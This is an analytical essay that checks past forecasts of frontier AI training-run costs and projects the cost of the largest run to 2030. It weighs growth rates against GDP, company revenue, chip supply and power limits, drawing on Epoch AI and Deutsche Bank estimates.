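Cottier's forecast for 2025 was within about 25% of Grok 4's estimated cost, the closest in the table. Some of this was luck, because his 90% range ran from $55 million to $1.5 billion. He also wrote that the biggest companies might plausibly be unwilling to spend $100 million on computing for a final run as soon as 2030, although OpenAI had already finished GPT-4 when he wrote this.

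It's too early to judge the growth rate he expected after 2025. At 1.6-fold a year, the largest run of 2026 would cost about $600 million, slightly below the low estimate for Astra.

The accuracy of Amodei's forecast depends heavily on what he meant by cost. His $1 billion figure for 2024 was about two and a half times too high for a single final run, but it was close to the computing cost of developing GPT-4.5 as a whole, which would have been about $860 million at the middle multiplier of 2.2. His figure of up to $10 billion was far too high for final runs in 2025 and is probably still too high in 2026. It would be reasonable as the cost of buying the hardware, since Astra's cluster must have cost at least $6 billion.

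Cottier and colleagues forecast spending on the amortised basis. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 would reach $1 billion at the end of 2026. Their forecast therefore looks likely to come true roughly on time, though it may be impossible to confirm.

### Where the errors came from

The superforecasters treated a pause as normal, just before ChatGPT gave companies a commercial reason to spend more. Cotra guessed that unpublished runs were ahead of published ones, and other forecasters could have done the same, but few of the tournament's written arguments considered this possibility.

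The boldest forecasters, including Brockman on compute, expected the fastest growth they could see to continue. Cotra's six-month doubling means fourfold growth a year, compared with 2.5-fold after GPT-3. Amodei could see actual plans, which should have helped, but companies can change them. After GPT-4.5, OpenAI found that its money was better spent on a smaller model with more reinforcement learning.

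Scott Alexander judges Cotra's spending predictions more favorably in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his review of her forecast on Astral Codex Ten. He uses a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Tom Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson were "pretty close" on companies' willingness to spend.

That verdict is about yearly growth in spending on chips and data centres, not Cotra's dollar figures for single runs, and the early figures weren't close. Alexander also notes that both models left out the length of training runs. Longer runs cost more even if the company buys no extra chips, so a good forecast of hardware budgets can still give a poor forecast of cost per run.

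### Projecting spending to 2030

A projection could reasonably start from either Grok 4 or Astra. Grok 4's $490 million is the best-supported recent estimate. Astra is newer and probably more expensive, but its cost estimate has a much wider range. The table uses $1.2 billion for Astra, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. The last column scales up Astra's $6 billion cluster at the same rate, assuming that runs don't get longer.

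| Growth per year | Largest run in mid-2030, from Grok 4 | Largest run in mid-2030, from Astra | Hardware for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (Cotra's rate after 2025) | $2.6 billion | $4.3 billion | $22 billion |
| 1.7-fold (growth in AI chip spending) | $7 billion | $9 billion | $46 billion |
| 2.4-fold (Cottier and colleagues) | $39 billion | $34 billion | $170 billion |
| 3.5-fold (Epoch AI, November 2026) | $260 billion | $150 billion | $730 billion |

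The 1.7-fold rate comes from two of Epoch AI's trends. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and each year a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as it did the year before. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the yearly growth in total chip spending, about 1.7-fold.

The projections depend far more on the growth rate than on the starting point. Starting from Astra instead of Grok 4 changes the projection at 2.4-fold growth by little more than a tenth, but raising the rate to 3.5-fold multiplies it by four to seven.

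### What 1% of GDP would mean

Carey and Cotra both based their limit of 1% of GDP on two American government projects. By Cotra's figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, an average of 0.3% a year, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years, an average of 0.9% a year. A single training run at 1% of GDP would therefore cost a larger share of GDP than either project did in an average year.

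US GDP is now a little over $30 trillion. If it grows 5% a year in current dollars, 1% of GDP will be about $380 billion in mid-2030. If the cost of the largest training run grows 2.4-fold a year, it would be about 0.1% of GDP in mid-2030 and would reach 1% in 2033. With 3.5-fold annual growth, it would be 0.4 to 0.7% of GDP in mid-2030 and would reach 1% within about a year.

Private companies already invest at this scale across all their projects combined. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together expect to spend nearly $800 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Sina's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026), a report on research by Deutsche Bank. That is about 2.5% of US GDP, although some of the money is spent abroad and not all of it is for AI.

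The old limit of 1% of GDP per run no longer looks impossible for private money, but it allows much more spending than it first appears to. If Astra cost $1.2 billion on a $6 billion cluster, a run costing 1% of GDP would need hardware worth about 5% of GDP. Hardware spending is a better comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, since someone has to pay for the hardware up front. If the 1% limit is applied to hardware, the 2.4-fold path is still below it in mid-2030, at roughly 0.4% of GDP, and the 3.5-fold path is at almost twice the limit.

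### Deutsche Bank's $900 billion

In October 2026, Deutsche Bank's research institute published a much larger figure in a report on when superintelligence might arrive and what it would be like. According to Sina's summary, the institute assumed that training a model at the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental work, would take 10^30 FLOP. Doing this in four months would require about 7.8 million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 26 gigawatts of power. The hardware would cost about $900 billion.

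The $900 billion is the cost of buying the hardware, not of a single run. The bank estimates that by 2030 the hardware might cost $200 billion and a single run about $20 billion. That ratio is sensible, because under Cottier and colleagues' formula machines lose about 11% of their value over a four-month run, or $21 billion for a $200 billion cluster. By the same formula, a run on $900 billion of today's chips would cost roughly $96 billion before electricity.

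The fall from $900 billion to $200 billion is also in line with recent progress. It requires computation per dollar to improve about 1.46-fold a year for four years, and Epoch AI currently puts the rate at 1.49-fold.

The assumption about chip speed is weaker. To perform 10^30 FLOP in four months, each of the 7.8 million chips would have to average about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP a second. That is 35% of the speed Nvidia quotes for training with 4-bit numbers, the least precise format the chip supports. Training with 8-bit numbers would take about twice as many chips and raise the hardware cost to around $1.8 trillion.

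This also explains why the bank's $20 billion is so much lower than the fastest projection in the table. Grok 4 cost $490 million for about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same price per FLOP, 10^30 FLOP would cost $980 billion, or about $130 billion if the price fell 1.49-fold a year for five years. The bank gets to $20 billion mainly because it counts cheaper 4-bit operations as equal to the more precise ones in older runs. Developers may well learn to train that way, but a FLOP counted in 2030 would then represent less computation than one counted in 2025.

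The estimate assumes that AGI requires 10^30 FLOP, so it can't be evidence for that figure, and nobody knows whether the figure is right. It is about 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute, and fivefold growth a year would reach it in the spring of 2030. The bank doesn't predict that anyone will build such a system. 张 reports in *生存还是毁灭？*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the bank's base case is that AI remains economically important without a sudden breakthrough.

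### Revenue and investors

OpenAI's recent record runs have cost between 2 and 7% of its annual revenue. At 5%, a $39 billion run would require revenue of $780 billion, roughly the current annual revenue of Amazon or Walmart. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow about 2.1-fold a year from its current $50 billion. If spending per run grew 3.5-fold a year, OpenAI would need revenue of $3–5 trillion, or growth of 3.1- to 3.6-fold a year.

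OpenAI grew faster than that until its sales levelled off in the autumn of 2026, so the lower path isn't absurd. But a company with $500 billion in sales can't grow as easily as one with $5 billion. A developer could also put a larger share of its revenue into one run, but it would have to spend less on research and customers or borrow more.

Investors can cover the gap for a while. Sina reports that capital spending at the cloud giants now exceeds their operating cash flow, and that they are borrowing more. Lenders expect repayment on a fixed schedule whether or not the next model succeeds, so borrowing makes the spending riskier.

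Earlier warnings that spending could not keep rising like this have come too soon. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 Deutsche Bank called the boom unsustainable because technology spending would not "remain parabolic". The consulting firm Bain estimated that revenue would fall $800 billion short of what was needed to pay for AI computing. Spending kept rising, and Deutsche Bank now thinks the largest companies could invest more than $1 trillion a year by about 2030. The warning may still prove right, but a forecaster who relied on it would have missed at least a year of growth.

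### Chips, power and other uses for the machines

The supply of chips is a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. If run costs grow 2.4-fold a year while total chip spending grows 1.7-fold, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips must rise about fourfold between Astra and mid-2030. If run costs grow 3.5-fold a year, it must rise about sixteenfold. A small share can rise for several years, but eventually one run would need a large part of the world's AI chip output.

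The hardware estimates support the same conclusion. If the five largest companies had a combined investment budget of $1 trillion, a $170 billion cluster would take about a sixth of it and a $730 billion cluster nearly three-quarters. Longer runs would reduce these figures, perhaps by half if runs reached nine months.

Getting enough power adds more delay than cost. At Deutsche Bank's ratio of 26 gigawatts to $900 billion of hardware, the $170 billion cluster would draw about 5 gigawatts and the $730 billion cluster about 21. According to Epoch AI, today's largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt site in about two years, but Sina reports waits of up to three years for some transformers. A developer that wants 5 gigawatts in 2030 needs to start ordering equipment soon.

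The computing capacity of the largest single site may already be growing more slowly. Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the record will have doubled about every eleven months, compared with every seven months in the recent past. Colossus 2 would need about 50 years to perform 10^30 FLOP at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Developers can spread a run over several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, so growth in training runs need not slow as much as growth in single-site capacity.

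Even a developer with enough chips has other uses for them. If Anthropic had been turning customers away for lack of chips in 2025, moving $1 billion of computing from inference to a training run would have cost it about $1.7 billion in sales. Chips seem to be scarce, since 张 reports that the price of renting a GPU for a year has risen by about a third in the past year. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and a company may learn more from a hundred medium-sized experiments than from one huge run.

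### The case for continued growth

Companies still spend such a small share of their budgets on final runs that these runs could become much larger without any growth in the total. A run that took a quarter of OpenAI's planned $50 billion computing budget for 2026 would cost $12.5 billion, about ten times the middle estimate for Astra. At 2.4-fold growth a year, spending per run would take more than two and a half years to rise from that estimate to $12.5 billion.

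Data centers big enough for the largest training runs of the next few years are already under construction. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by early 2028, and a 90-day run on all of them would cost $16 billion at $2 per H100-hour. If spending per run grows 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4, the largest run at that point would cost $4.4 billion. If it grows 3.5-fold a year, the run would cost $11 billion. The smaller run would use just over a quarter of Hyperion for 90 days, while the larger would use about 70%, so Meta would have to stop most other work there.

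Companies are also adopting AI tools about three times as fast as they adopted the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing, according to Sina's account of a Deutsche Bank report. AI revenue outside China should pass $200 billion in 2026, up from less than $1 billion in 2022. If customers keep paying more for better models, spending per run can rise with sales, without investors having to contribute more.

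Developers are also gaining access to more investors. In *AI IPOs 101*, a Deutsche Bank paper written before Anthropic filed to go public, Cox (2026) expects share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI to bring the industry unprecedented funding, along with more transparency and accountability. Public shareholders could therefore make it harder to justify an expensive run that disappoints, although Anthropic's founders will keep most of the votes.

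Some motives for spending don't depend on ordinary sales. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament who expected higher costs mentioned a national or international megaproject and competition between the United States and China. One team thought AI able to run its own experiments would be "beyond valuation". A company that believed its next model could do much of its research might reasonably spend more on that model than customers would ever pay for it.

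Epoch AI thinks current trends are likely to continue through 2030. For the cost of the largest run, this is most believable at the lower growth rates. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would require a great deal of money and several gigawatts of power, but companies are already building on that scale. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would require one project to use most of the investment budget of the five largest spenders, which probably won't happen without government backing or an economic boom caused by AI.

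The most expensive run of 2030 will probably cost between $7 billion and $40 billion at rental prices. The lower figure applies if spending per run grows only as fast as total spending on AI chips, and the upper one if it keeps growing at the rate Cottier and colleagues found. Given how past forecasts have done, a result outside that range would not be surprising.
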